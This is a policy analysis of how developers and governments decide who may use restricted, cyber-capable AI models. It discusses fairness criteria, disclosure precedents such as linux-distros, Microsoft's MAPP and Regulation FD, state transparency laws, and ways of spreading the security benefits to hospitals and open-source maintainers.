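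Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That could bring the centre money and influence, or lead it to soften findings that displease the president or the industry. Published results would help outsiders tell whether it had softened them. People may also suspect a developer of softening the results of its own tests, but its customers and independent evaluators can sometimes repeat those tests.

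Favouritism by Anthropic might mean preferring an organisation that buys its services, whereas a White House that chooses the users might punish a company that defies it. In March, a federal judge paused measures that the administration had taken against Anthropic after the company's dispute with the Pentagon. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, she called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" and noted that the Pentagon could simply have stopped using Claude. A senior Pentagon official called the ruling a disgrace and said it was full of factual errors.

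The treatment of GPT-5.6 is evidence that the June directive was not another punishment, though that history gives reason to suspect it was. As Mowshowitz observed, OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration and also had to limit its model. The government gave Anthropic an ultimatum and OpenAI a request, but Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to everyone when the government acted. The delays were also similar, at 18 days for Fable 5 and 13 for GPT-5.6. Officials may well have treated similar cases the same way, but they have published no reasons that would let anyone check.

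Even when the government is impartial, letting it decide for every developer means that one mistake can deny a user all of their models. Suppose three developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a deserving hospital, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three refuse it is 0.1%. If one government office decides for all three with the same error rate, the chance is 10%. But the single office is better at stopping a criminal who poses as a defender. If he has a 10% chance of fooling each developer or the office, he gets at least one model 27% of the time when the developers decide separately and 10% of the time when the office decides.

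Having the government choose the users therefore suits a capability for which admitting one wrong user would be catastrophic, perhaps in biology. For finding software flaws, where many hospitals need help and a fraudulent user's account can be closed, letting several developers each choose their own users is safer for applicants and may be acceptable for the public. Developers who share a blacklist can still all shut out the same company, so competition between them only partly protects applicants.

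Courts can restrain officials in ways they can seldom restrain a private seller, as the March ruling showed. But the export-control Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies, which leaves mainly constitutional claims. An informal request is even harder to contest. After the June directive, a lawyer could at least show a judge the letter, but a company that could not get GPT-5.6 had no order to challenge, and OpenAI could say it had agreed to the limits.

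Foreign users lost the most when the government chose who could use the models. On 2 June, the day Trump signed his order, Anthropic was expanding Glasswing abroad. Ten days later a foreign customer could lose both models overnight, and when Mythos 5 partly returned, only US organisations could use it. A developer has a commercial reason to keep customers abroad, although it may still judge some of them too risky. Officials answer to American voters, so they may favour a careless firm in Ohio over a careful hospital in France. European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in June, but according to RUSI they did not discuss the directive.

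### What public authority adds

A government can hold competing developers to the same restriction, which no careful developer can do alone. After Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April, OpenAI soon released a comparable model to its customers. A common rule could have given defenders more time, and neither company would have lost business to the other by obeying it. Officials can also use intelligence that developers lack and send help to hospitals that no developer would choose first. These are good reasons for public authority over the most dangerous models, provided that the rule also covers open models.

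Most of these benefits do not depend on secrecy. Publishing who decides, what an applicant must prove and how long a review may last would tell an attacker very little about breaking into a hospital. Some secrecy about the tests is justified, but that is no reason to make excluded companies guess at the procedure. The White House Accord of September set duties for developers but still left unclear when, how and on what grounds the government may intervene, as the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* pointed out.

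If the executive branch chooses users without published rules, applicants can be worse off than when the developer chose. When Anthropic alone decides, a hospital it refuses knows who refused it. If officials approve the partner list in private, Anthropic can blame the government, and the government can reply that the scheme is voluntary. The hospital then cannot tell which of them refused it or make either explain why.

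## What should be made public about access decisions?

A hospital that cannot find out who denied it access to a model, or why, is in much the same position as a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for a treatment without explanation. In *Limits to Health Care* (1997), the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked when an insurer's limits on care are legitimate, and called their answer accountability for reasonableness.

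*Does accountability for reasonableness work?* explains that the framework assumes people agree more easily on a fair process than on principles for dividing a budget. Reasonable people may never agree on whether a developer should give banks access before hospitals, but they may still agree on how the developer should decide.

### Four conditions for a fair refusal

The first condition, publicity, requires decision-makers to give the public access to their decisions and the reasons for them. *What do District Health Planners in Tanzania think about improving priority setting* adds that leaders must go beyond transparency and actively send this information to everyone. A developer that posts its criteria on a web page for security specialists has been transparent, but to meet the condition it would also have to tell rural hospitals and water companies that the model exists and how to apply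 for access, perhaps through their trade associations.

The second condition, relevance, requires decisions to rest on evidence and principles that fair-minded people accept as relevant. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* defines fair-minded people as those who seek terms they can justify to each other. For access to a model, relevant considerations include how many people depend on an applicant's systems and how securely the applicant would handle the account, but not whether it buys the developer's other products.

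Good reasons do not fully satisfy the relevance condition unless the decision-maker states them. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities of a wait time management initiative* assessed a Canadian programme for reducing waits for treatment. Most of its expert panels relied on similar, justifiable factors, but they did not state their reasons or apply them consistently, and the public took no part. The programme therefore met the relevance condition only partially, as would a developer with a sensible but unwritten access policy.

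The third condition, revision and appeal, requires that people can challenge a decision and that the decision-maker can change it in response. Appeals also help the decision-maker find bad rules. If ten small hospitals win appeals against the same staffing requirement, the developer should probably change the requirement.

The fourth condition, enforcement, means that someone makes sure the other three are met, through either voluntary or public regulation. Voluntary regulation may not meet Bovens's test of accountability, which requires that the decision-maker could face consequences.

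### Where the comparison with health care fails

An insurer refuses a treatment because paying for one patient leaves less money for others. A developer may similarly be short of computing power, but it also restricts access for safety, because every extra user adds to the chance of misuse or a leak. An applicant's trustworthiness is therefore relevant to the decision, unlike a patient's. Publishing the reasons for a decision is also riskier for a developer than for an insurer, because attackers can read them.

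The third difference is that appeals correct only wrongful refusals, because they come from applicants who were refused. A wrongful approval may harm people who have never heard of the applicant, such as patients at a hospital the applicant attacks, and they will not appeal. Appeals alone would therefore tend to widen access, so someone else has to check a sample of approvals.

Critics have also attacked the framework within health care. *The ethical canary* notes that people disagree about what makes a procedure fair, and that the framework leaves it unclear which reasons count as relevant. The bioethicist Rid, in *Justice and procedure*, asked how following the procedure makes a decision fair. These objections are serious for decisions about access to models, because almost everyone accepts national security as a relevant reason, but outsiders cannot tell whether it justifies a particular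 refusal.

The framework still has a more modest use, which is to let outsiders check whether a developer sticks to its published reasons, even though those reasons may not be the right ones. If a developer says publicly that it refused a hospital because the hospital lacks multi-factor authentication, it will find it awkward to admit a business partner that also lacks it.

### The linux-distros list

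People who maintain versions of the Linux operating system, known as distributions, share a private mailing list called linux-distros. Members learn about security flaws before the public does, so that they can prepare fixes. The list's moderator has to decide who gets early warnings that would also help attackers, much as a developer has to decide who gets access to a restricted model.

The moderator of the (linux-)distros mailing lists, who writes as Solar Designer, published formal membership criteria in June 2017 and invited comments on them. Each applicant must post its request in a new thread on a public mailing list (Solar Designer, 2017, *accepting new members to (linux-)distros lists*), so anyone can see who has applied and what they claim. When someone from a large Chinese cloud company asked how to join, Solar Designer publicly pointed to the same criteria and to examples of earlier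 requests (Solar Designer, 2023, *How can I join the linux-distros mailing list and become a representative?*).

The moderator gave reasons for refusals even before the formal criteria existed. In April 2014 he admitted Amazon's version of Linux and turned down Qlustar, a much smaller distribution. Qlustar's representative thanked him for his "fair reasoning", said he could live with the decision, and said he might reapply after meeting more of the criteria (rf (2014), in *Request for linux-distros list membership*). This is only one reply, and other refused applicants may have felt differently. But the representative accepted the decision even though a far bigger company was admitted the same day, and he would have had little reason to accept it if the moderator had not explained it.

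The list also limits how long members can keep a flaw secret. In 2014 the maximum was 14 to 19 days, depending on the day of the week, after which somebody had to publish the details. The moderator had to enforce this limit. Openwall (2014), the project that runs the list, shows him sending three messages in one day to get members to clarify their publication dates and keep them within the limit. He also asked for a volunteer to track every issue.

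Companies may want to join a security mailing list for reasons other than security. After the OpenSSL encryption software attracted wide attention in 2015, several asked to join the linux-distros list or sent reminders. Solar Designer (2015), in *membership request to the closed linux-distros security mailing list*, thought this was "primarily about PR, and only secondarily about security". Developers of restricted models should expect similar applicants, which is another reason to ask applicants for evidence of how they will use their access.

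### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft has run a larger scheme, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), since 2008. It gives security companies details of flaws shortly before Microsoft releases the fixes, so that their products can block attacks on customers who have not yet installed the fixes.

Microsoft publishes the eligibility rules for its partner programme. A partner must sign a confidentiality agreement, sell products that protect Microsoft's customers, show that it can keep data safe, and disclose any duty to report flaws to others. It must also not make attack tools, including those for penetration testing. Partners get between six hours' and five days' notice, depending on their record and legal duties, and a few also join an invitation-only group that tests Microsoft's guidance. After each release, partners report on how they used the information. Microsoft lists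 the partners on its website and lets them advertise their membership. Only the programme's operations and data are confidential.

Information from the programme leaked in 2012. In March, code for attacking a flaw in Windows appeared online after Microsoft had given partners the details under a strict confidentiality agreement, according to Microsoft's *Proof of Concept Code Available for MS12-020* (2012). SecurityWeek reported that the code contained markers used by Microsoft's own security team, which pointed to a source inside the programme. In May, Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) announced that the company had removed a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its agreement. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak* noted that Microsoft did not say how it had identified DPTech or exactly what DPTech had done.

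The next suspected leaks were harder to resolve. In 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese partners of leaking information about flaws in its Exchange email servers, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2025). In summer 2025, attackers used flaws in its SharePoint software to break into more than 400 government agencies and companies. MAPP members had received notices about SharePoint on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Dustin Childs, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, thought a member had probably used the notices to build the attack, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Microsoft investigated but did not disclose its findings, and a spokesman said there were "multiple working theories on the cause".

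Microsoft then reduced what it gives partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. Since 2021, Chinese law has required such reports within 48 hours. Claims Journal reported in August 2025 that these partners would get only a general description of flaws, at the same time as the repairs. Microsoft's current rules allow them to get general information six hours before the repairs, but no code that demonstrates the flaw.

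This is a relevant reason in Daniels and Sabin's sense, because even an honest company can be legally required to pass on what it learns. Microsoft also described the restriction in terms of this legal duty, so a company in any country can work out whether the restriction applies to it. But the change reduces protection for the Chinese partners' customers, and without the findings, outsiders cannot judge whether the SharePoint attacks justified it.

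The 2012 leak came from a partner that Microsoft had admitted, and nothing suggests that publishing the rules or the list of partners caused it. That is some evidence that a scheme can publish its rules and membership while protecting its contents. The evidence is weaker for AI models, because the information Microsoft shares loses most of its value to attackers once customers install the patches, whereas an approved user's account with a model may stay valuable for months.

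### Regulation FD

The third precedent deals with unfair advantage. Company executives used to tell favoured analysts about poor sales before other investors heard. In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, adopted Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"). If a company deliberately gives important unpublished information to market professionals, or to shareholders likely to trade on it, it must publish the information at the same time. If an executive discloses such information by accident, the company must publish it promptly, usually within 24 hours. The company may still share the information privately with someone who expressly agrees to keep it confidential.

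The rule seems to have had an effect. The economists Andreas Gintschel and Stanimir Markov found in 2004 that analysts' forecasts and recommendations moved share prices 28% less than before the rule, which suggests that analysts had less private information to pass on. Enforcement can be slow. In 2022 the telephone company AT&T paid $6.25 million to settle SEC charges that in 2016 its staff had told analysts at about 20 firms about weak smartphone sales.

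A developer can publish its criteria for access to a dangerous model, and its reasons for restricting access, on the day the first outside partner gets the model. A security firm left out of the first group would then know about the restriction and could start preparing its application immediately. The first group would still have a head start, which the developer cannot remedy by publishing a dangerous model.

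The exception for confidentiality works less well for models. An adviser who agrees to keep a company's sales figures secret generally may not trade on them, but a bank that keeps a developer's secrets can still use the model to get ahead of a bank without access. Confidentiality agreements therefore do not make selective access fair, even when everyone follows them.

### What to disclose, and to whom

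The precedents suggest deciding separately for each piece of information who should see it and when, since few secrets need to be kept from everyone forever. In the table, "regulator" means any outside body that can read confidential records.

| Item | Value of disclosure | Security cost | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability that triggered the restriction | Outsiders can judge whether the danger is real | Details may show attackers a method | Public: type of ability and test scores. Regulator: methods |
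| Access criteria | Applicants can prepare, and outsiders can check for consistency | Impostors learn what to fake | Public, except for fraud checks |
| Recipients | Reveals favouritism and gaps in coverage | Attackers learn whose accounts to steal | Regulator: full list at once. Public: large suppliers at once, vulnerable organisations later |
| Refusals | Reveals unfair patterns | Attackers learn who lacks protection | Applicant: reasons. Public: totals by reason. Regulator: case files |
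| Commercial ties | Shows whether partners get preference | Almost none | Public: totals and large ownership stakes. Regulator: contracts |
| Confidentiality terms | Shows what recipients cannot say | Almost none for standard wording | Public |
| Incidents | Shows whether the restriction is working | Others may copy an attack that still works | Regulator: within a day. Public: once the gap is closed |
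| End date or event | Stops a temporary limit from becoming permanent | Small | Public, from the first day |

Publishing a test score for the capability that triggered an access decision gives attackers very little help. AISI published how often Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack, and this did not give anyone the means to repeat it. When even the type of capability is sensitive, as it may have been with the encryption weaknesses of 2026, the developer can give the regulator the dates and details in confidence and publish them once people have changed their systems.

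The hardest question is whether to name the recipients. Suppose publishing the names of 200 recipients led attackers to target them, raising each one's chance of leaking access from 0.2% to 0.3%. The chance of at least one leak would rise from 33% to 45%. This is a good reason not to publish every hospital's name straight away. It hardly applies to Microsoft or Google, whose access any attacker would guess, or to security firms that advertise their approval, and it doesn't justify keeping the list from a regulator.

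Published figures should show how many applicants in each group met the security requirements as well as how many were approved, because totals of approvals and refusals can mislead on their own. Suppose a developer approves 60 of 100 applicants that are already its customers and 30 of 100 that are not. If 80 of the customers and 40 of the others met the requirements, the developer approved three quarters of the qualified applicants in each group, and customers had no advantage at the final stage. A regulator should also check the requirements themselves, because the developer could have written them to suit its customers.

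The confidentiality terms should be public so that outsiders can tell whether partners were free to criticise the model. Microsoft's practice of publishing membership but keeping data confidential would also suit model access, provided partners could publish general lessons and criticism.

Attackers can do little with an end date, though it lets them know when to expect wider access. Everyone already knows when MAPP's head starts end, because Microsoft releases its main fixes on a fixed day each month. A known date also gives defenders a deadline. The developer can extend the restriction if the danger persists, as long as it publishes a new reason.

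### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys such a model. The report must include "Any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses of the frontier model", according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

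A restricted release seems to trigger this duty. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to repair their own systems, so the exception would be hard to claim for them. But the duty covers only generally applicable restrictions on uses. A ban on writing exploits would count, and a requirement to apply for approval probably would too. The duty would not cover the names of approved users, the number of refusals or a confidentiality clause negotiated with one partner.

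A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. The legislature's findings in the bill list competition as one of the benefits of transparency, but the law does not require developers to disclose information that would show whether they favour their business partners.

SB 53's incident rules leave another gap. Developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office, but unauthorised access to a model's weights qualifies only if it leads to death or injury. Using a stolen hospital account to run a restricted model would not count under that heading, though any serious harm that resulted might count under another. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law.

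SB 53 contains a rule that would suit access decisions well. A developer may remove information from a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the complete version for five years. Readers then at least know that something is missing, and an investigator can later see what was removed.

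New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes New York's transparency reports as identical to California's, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same duty to publish "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions". New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but people affected by a violation cannot sue under the Act.

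The New York law comes closer to revealing commercial ties. A large, privately held developer must tell a state office who owns 5% or more of it. The office could check whether those investors also got early access to the developer's model if it had a list of approved users, but the law does not require one.

In the European Union, developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office on the risks of their most capable models and the safeguards they use. The Code lists limiting access to vetted users as one possible safeguard, so the AI Office should learn when a developer restricts access in this way. Signatories publish only a "summarised version" of their reports, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. *California Enacts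 AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also contrasts California, where reports go to the public, with the EU, where they go to regulators.

The EU Code calls on developers to give independent evaluators "appropriate access" but, as RUSI pointed out, does not define the term. Neither the Code nor the two state laws requires a developer to disclose which organisations it has admitted, which it has refused, or when a restriction will end.

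### A one-page access notice

The notice below is an example of what a company could publish under a fuller duty to disclose. Fenwick AI, its model Heron 4, the outside reviewer and all the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Heron 4, without cyber safeguards. A version with safeguards is open to everyone |
| Dates | First outside access and first notice: 1 March 2027. This update: 1 June 2027 |
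| Who decides | Fenwick AI. The government received the list of users but did not approve or veto anyone |
| Reason for restriction | Heron 4 wrote working exploits for 14 of 20 test flaws without help. The best public model managed 5 |
| Permitted use | Finding, confirming and repairing flaws in systems the user owns or has permission to test |
| Criteria | Confirmed identity, a defensive purpose, multi-factor authentication, and a named person responsible for the account |
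| How to apply | Online form, free of charge. Decision within 10 working days, or 24 hours during an attack |
| Recipients | 300 organisations: 40 invited before applications opened and 260 approved applicants. Fenwick names 215 on its website and will name the other 85, mainly hospitals and utilities, on 1 March 2028. The regulator has all 300 names |
| Applications | 420 received: 260 approved, 110 refused, 50 awaiting a decision |
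| Reasons for refusal | 60 lacked the required protections, 30 had no defensive purpose, and Fenwick could not confirm the identity of 20 |
| Commercial ties | Among applicants with the required protections, Fenwick approved 76 of 90 existing customers and 184 of 220 others. Of the 40 invited organisations, 31 were customers. One recipient owns 6% of Fenwick |
| Confidentiality | Users may not publish details of unrepaired flaws. They may publish anything else, including criticism of Heron 4 |
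| Incidents | One. On 14 April a thief used a stolen access key for three hours. Fenwick cancelled the key and told the regulator the same day |
| Appeals | An outside reviewer can overturn a refusal. It has decided 14 appeals and allowed 4, which the approvals above include |
| End of restriction | 1 September 2027, or 30 days after a public model solves 14 of the 20 tests, whichever comes first. Fenwick must publish reasons for any extension |
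| Information withheld | Test tasks and fraud checks, because attackers could use them. The regulator has both |

A hospital that Fenwick refused could use the notice to see whether its problem was common, how to appeal, and how long it might have to wait. An attacker would learn that Heron 4 can write exploits and that 215 organisations, mostly obvious ones, have access, but not how to write an exploit or which hospitals have accounts.

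The notice also helps outsiders question Fenwick's decisions. Fenwick approved about 84% of qualified applicants whether or not they were customers, so the application process looks even-handed. But 78% of the 40 organisations it invited were customers, compared with 29% of those that applied and were approved. Perhaps Fenwick invited the companies whose software mattered most, and these happened to be customers. A journalist could ask Fenwick to explain the invitations, and a regulator could read the files.

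Fenwick would be reporting on itself, and it could classify a refusal under whichever heading looked best. The regulator can limit this risk because it holds the full list and the case files, and can compare a sample of them with the published totals. If no regulator has the records, a developer could fill in every field and still mislead readers.

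## How can the benefits reach people outside the first circle?

A hospital that cannot use a restricted model may still be safer because of it. In *Democratising AI* (2023), Seger, Ovadya and colleagues separated four goals that AI companies had all been calling "democratisation":

- wider use, so that more people can operate AI systems
- wider development, so that more people can help design, build and test them
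- wider sharing of the profits that AI companies make
- a wider say in how people use, build and share AI

People can therefore benefit from a model without using it themselves. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from operating it, and a malicious user could use it to search for new toxins. A licensed laboratory could instead run the tool under controls and supply the medicines to anyone who needs them. Glasswing works in a similar way when a supplier uses Mythos to repair its software and sends the hospital the new version.

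These goals can conflict. If the people affected by a dangerous model want it to stay restricted, giving them a say will narrow its use. Seger and colleagues would follow their decision, because they think wider use is good only when it serves the interests and values of those it affects. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024), however, found that papers on language processing and machine learning mainly used "democratization" to mean easier access and use, and that 75% did not state its purpose.

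*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) sets out milestones for giving the public more influence, and counts Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as first steps. Anthropic worked on Glasswing's June expansion with companies, maintainers and officials, a much narrower group than the people the flaws put at risk.

Shared profits are unlikely to help the hospital soon. Seger and colleagues describe a proposal called the Windfall Clause, under which a company would promise to donate part of its profits once they exceeded a large fraction of the world's economic output, such as 1%, or more than $1 trillion a year.

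### Repairs without access

Receiving patches from a supplier is the cheapest route for the hospital, because the supplier pays for the scan and the patch, and the hospital only has to test and install it. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Palo Alto Networks' customers get these patches even if they don't know about Mythos.

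Repairs can also reach other countries more easily than access to the model can. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard lists a high-severity flaw in DHIS2, free software that health ministries in many poorer countries use to collect data from clinics. Once a ministry installs a repaired version, its patients' data is safer, even if nobody in the country can use Mythos.

But a repair may not reach everyone who needs it. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses "backport gaps", where developers fix a flaw in a project's main code but not in a version they have released. The hospital runs the released version, so the fix does not protect it. A single flaw may also need many repairs. According to *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (Help Net Security, 2026), one flaw in the image software ImageMagick can spread to eighteen or more packaged variants.

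Partners can share methods as well as patches. Anthropic gives qualifying security teams the scanning tools that it and its partners developed, and Cisco has published the specification for a system like its own. Such tools and specifications can be copied at almost no cost, but they help only organisations with staff who can run a scan and judge the results.

### Credits and donations

Anthropic has also directly supported people who secure shared software. The table combines the amounts on Anthropic's Glasswing page with two other commitments. Willison (2026) reports the first, to the foundation behind the Python programming language, in *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation*. The second is the Defender Advantage Fund, which Anthropic announced in August.

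| Commitment | Amount | Form | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million | Credits | Partners and other participants |
| Project Glasswing | $2.5 million | Money | Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, through the Linux Foundation |
| Project Glasswing | $1.5 million | Money | Apache Software Foundation |
| Python partnership | $1.5 million over two years | Money | Python Software Foundation |
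| Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million | Credits | Organisations that patch open-source software, automate the work or try new approaches |

Only about 4% of this support is money. The rest is credits, which let an organisation use Claude without paying and so help it find flaws and draft repairs. Credits cost Anthropic only the computing power, which is different from their listed price. Recipients can't spend them elsewhere, so they can't cover living expenses for a volunteer who needs to take a month off work to deal with reports.

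There is some evidence that direct support works. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) says that its Secure Open Source Fund helped 67 projects speed up their fixes. But GitHub was describing its own programme, and projects that apply for help may already be the keenest to improve.

The donor also decides which projects to fund. Anthropic is starting the Defender Advantage Fund with a few large pilot grants, which should make it easier to learn what works but leaves most small projects waiting. A foundation that pools money from many donors would depend less on any one of them.

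### A public version, in stages

A developer can also widen access step by step as it gains confidence in its safeguards. The table shows how long different groups waited for Mythos-class models after Glasswing began.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Days after the first partners |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, once they met the security requirements | 56 |
| 9 June | Everyone, through Fable 5, but not for cybersecurity work | 63 |
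| 21 August | Enterprise customers, through Claude Security's scans | 136 |
| September | Everyone, for finding flaws but not for writing exploits | At least 147 |
| 6 October | Verified security professionals and organisations | 182 |

The public got most of the model after nine weeks but had to wait about five months for its ability to find security flaws. That order makes sense if this ability is the dangerous part. But it meant the less capable public version did little at first for the hospital's security, though hospital researchers and administrators could use Fable for other work.

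The developer decides how quickly access widens, and outsiders can find the pace hard to predict. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities, and a week later it released Fable 5. A government can also interrupt the process, as happened with the June export-control directive.

Wider access costs the developer little once the safeguards exist, but a hospital still has to pay to use the model and for someone to act on the results. A hospital without security staff would gain more from a service that repaired its systems than from access to the model.

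### More reports than repairs

A free scan can make things worse for the volunteers who maintain open-source software. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70 by August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. If each takes four hours, the work has grown from 36 hours a month to 280, or nearly two full-time jobs.

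At first the main problem was false reports. Early in 2026, the curl project stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because so many of them did not exist. Then the models improved. *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk given on 6 October by curl's lead developer (Stenberg, 2026), described reports that were mostly accurate about the code but often wrong about whether a bug threatened security. Better reports take longer to assess because nobody can dismiss them at a glance.

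Wider access to the same tools also produces duplicate reports. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people kept reporting the same findings, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). If ten researchers scan the same program with the same model, the maintainers may have to read ten reports to learn about one flaw. Even Google has struggled. It stopped accepting reports to its reward programme for open-source software on 1 October and will reconsider the programme in early 2027, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*.

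In a Linux Foundation survey, maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern (Zorz 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). A scan for critical software is most likely to target these projects.

According to Anthropic's figures, it sent maintainers about 21 reports a day between 22 May and 2 November, and they released about three repairs a day. That is about seven reports to each repair, an improvement on the spring, when the security company Tuskira put the ratio at 16.5. But the number of reports without a known repair tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458. Maintainers had replied to 71% of the reports by November, so the delay comes mostly from the work that follows a reply.

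Some of these reports are mistaken and need no repair. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Maintainers get the information sooner this way, but they have to sort it themselves.

Other programmes do more of the work before they contact a project. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. The security firm Trail of Bits offers patches along with its reports. Of the 2,036 potential bugs it has reported in one initiative, maintainers have accepted fixes for 466, or 23%, and another 213 fixes await a decision. Anthropic's share is 12%. The programmes cover different projects and periods, so the patches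 may not explain the difference.

A suggested patch may also save less time than it seems. Stenberg said that assessing a report takes hours to days, but that curl's developers can usually fix a flaw quickly once they have confirmed it. If other projects are similar, they most need people to check the reports.

If checking a report takes one working day, one person would need about 20 years to check all 4,458 unrepaired reports. At $150,000 a year, this would cost about $3 million, less than Anthropic donated under Glasswing, so a large developer could easily afford it. Finding people who understand each of the 680 projects and whom the maintainers trust is much harder.

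Companies and foundations have announced at least five initiatives to share this work, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites and IBM and Red Hat's Project Lightwell. These initiatives could help a lot if they agree on who scans what. If each initiative scans the same popular library independently, its maintainers will get at least five sets of reports.

### Public money, computers and models

Thousands of companies use open-source software, but few help repair it. A company that pays for a repair also protects its competitors, so each has a reason to let others pay. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning, written for the Association for Computing Machinery, that AI coding tools add to maintainers' work while many projects lack reliable funding for upkeep.

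Pooled funding deals with part of this problem. The Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation will manage the money and use it to work directly with maintainers. It would pay about 83 people $150,000 each for one year. But flaws keep appearing, and a maintainer cannot plan a career around a single grant. As with roads, regular public funding would suit the work better.

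Public computing lets researchers test models and build their own without depending on a developer's goodwill. The United States began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. The National Science Foundation runs it, and other agencies and companies contribute computing time, data and software. The task force that designed the full programme estimated it would cost $2.6 billion over six years, and the pilot has been far smaller. In 2025 the foundation invited bids for a centre to run a more permanent version.

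California's CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, is at an earlier stage. SB 53 calls for a group to design it and report by 1 January 2027, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The law sets no budget or computing capacity for the cluster itself.

Britain has gone further by building Isambard-AI, a £225 million public supercomputer in Bristol that opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Meta planned to own 350,000 chips of the same generation by the end of 2024, about 64 times as many, and leading developers have expanded greatly since. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, cites a forecast that training a single leading model will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Even at full scale, the American resource would cost about $430 million a year, and many research projects would share it.

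Public computers are therefore a poor way to compete with the best developers, but they could run existing models for people who have none of their own. Running a model is much cheaper than training one. According to University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public models could complete more than half the steps of a simulated attack on a company network for about £65 an attempt. At that price, testing 1,000 hospitals once each would cost £65,000 in computing. Setting up the tests safely and fixing the weaknesses they found would cost far more.

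A public service of this kind could use an open-weight model, which no developer can switch off. Some of these models have had public funding from the start. With French government support, more than 1,000 volunteers spent a year building BLOOM, a language model that worked in 46 languages. Swiss public universities released another, Apertus, in 2025. These projects show that public money can help a wider group develop models and serve languages that companies neglect.

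France, Japan, South Korea, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have all invested heavily in AI but have not matched the leading companies' models, according to the United States Studies Centre. A hospital service would therefore probably do better with the strongest open-weight model available, even if a company trained it. Governments could still fund public models for research and local languages, where being a little behind matters less. For the most dangerous abilities, the dispute over whether publishing weights is safe applies to governments as much as to companies.

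### Access for other countries

Anthropic declined to name the organisations that joined Glasswing in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Business Today (2026) reported that the Financial Times had identified 14 of their countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Financial News (2026) reported that the recipients included Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and SK Telecom.

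None of the 14 countries is in Africa or Latin America, and India is the only middle-income one. The list is incomplete, and Anthropic said it intended to reach many more places. Its preference for software that affects over 100 million people also favours countries with large technology companies.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the EU agency that works on cybersecurity for all member states, would gain access by joining Glasswing. An agency like this is a good recipient when places are scarce because it can share general lessons with countries that have no partner of their own.

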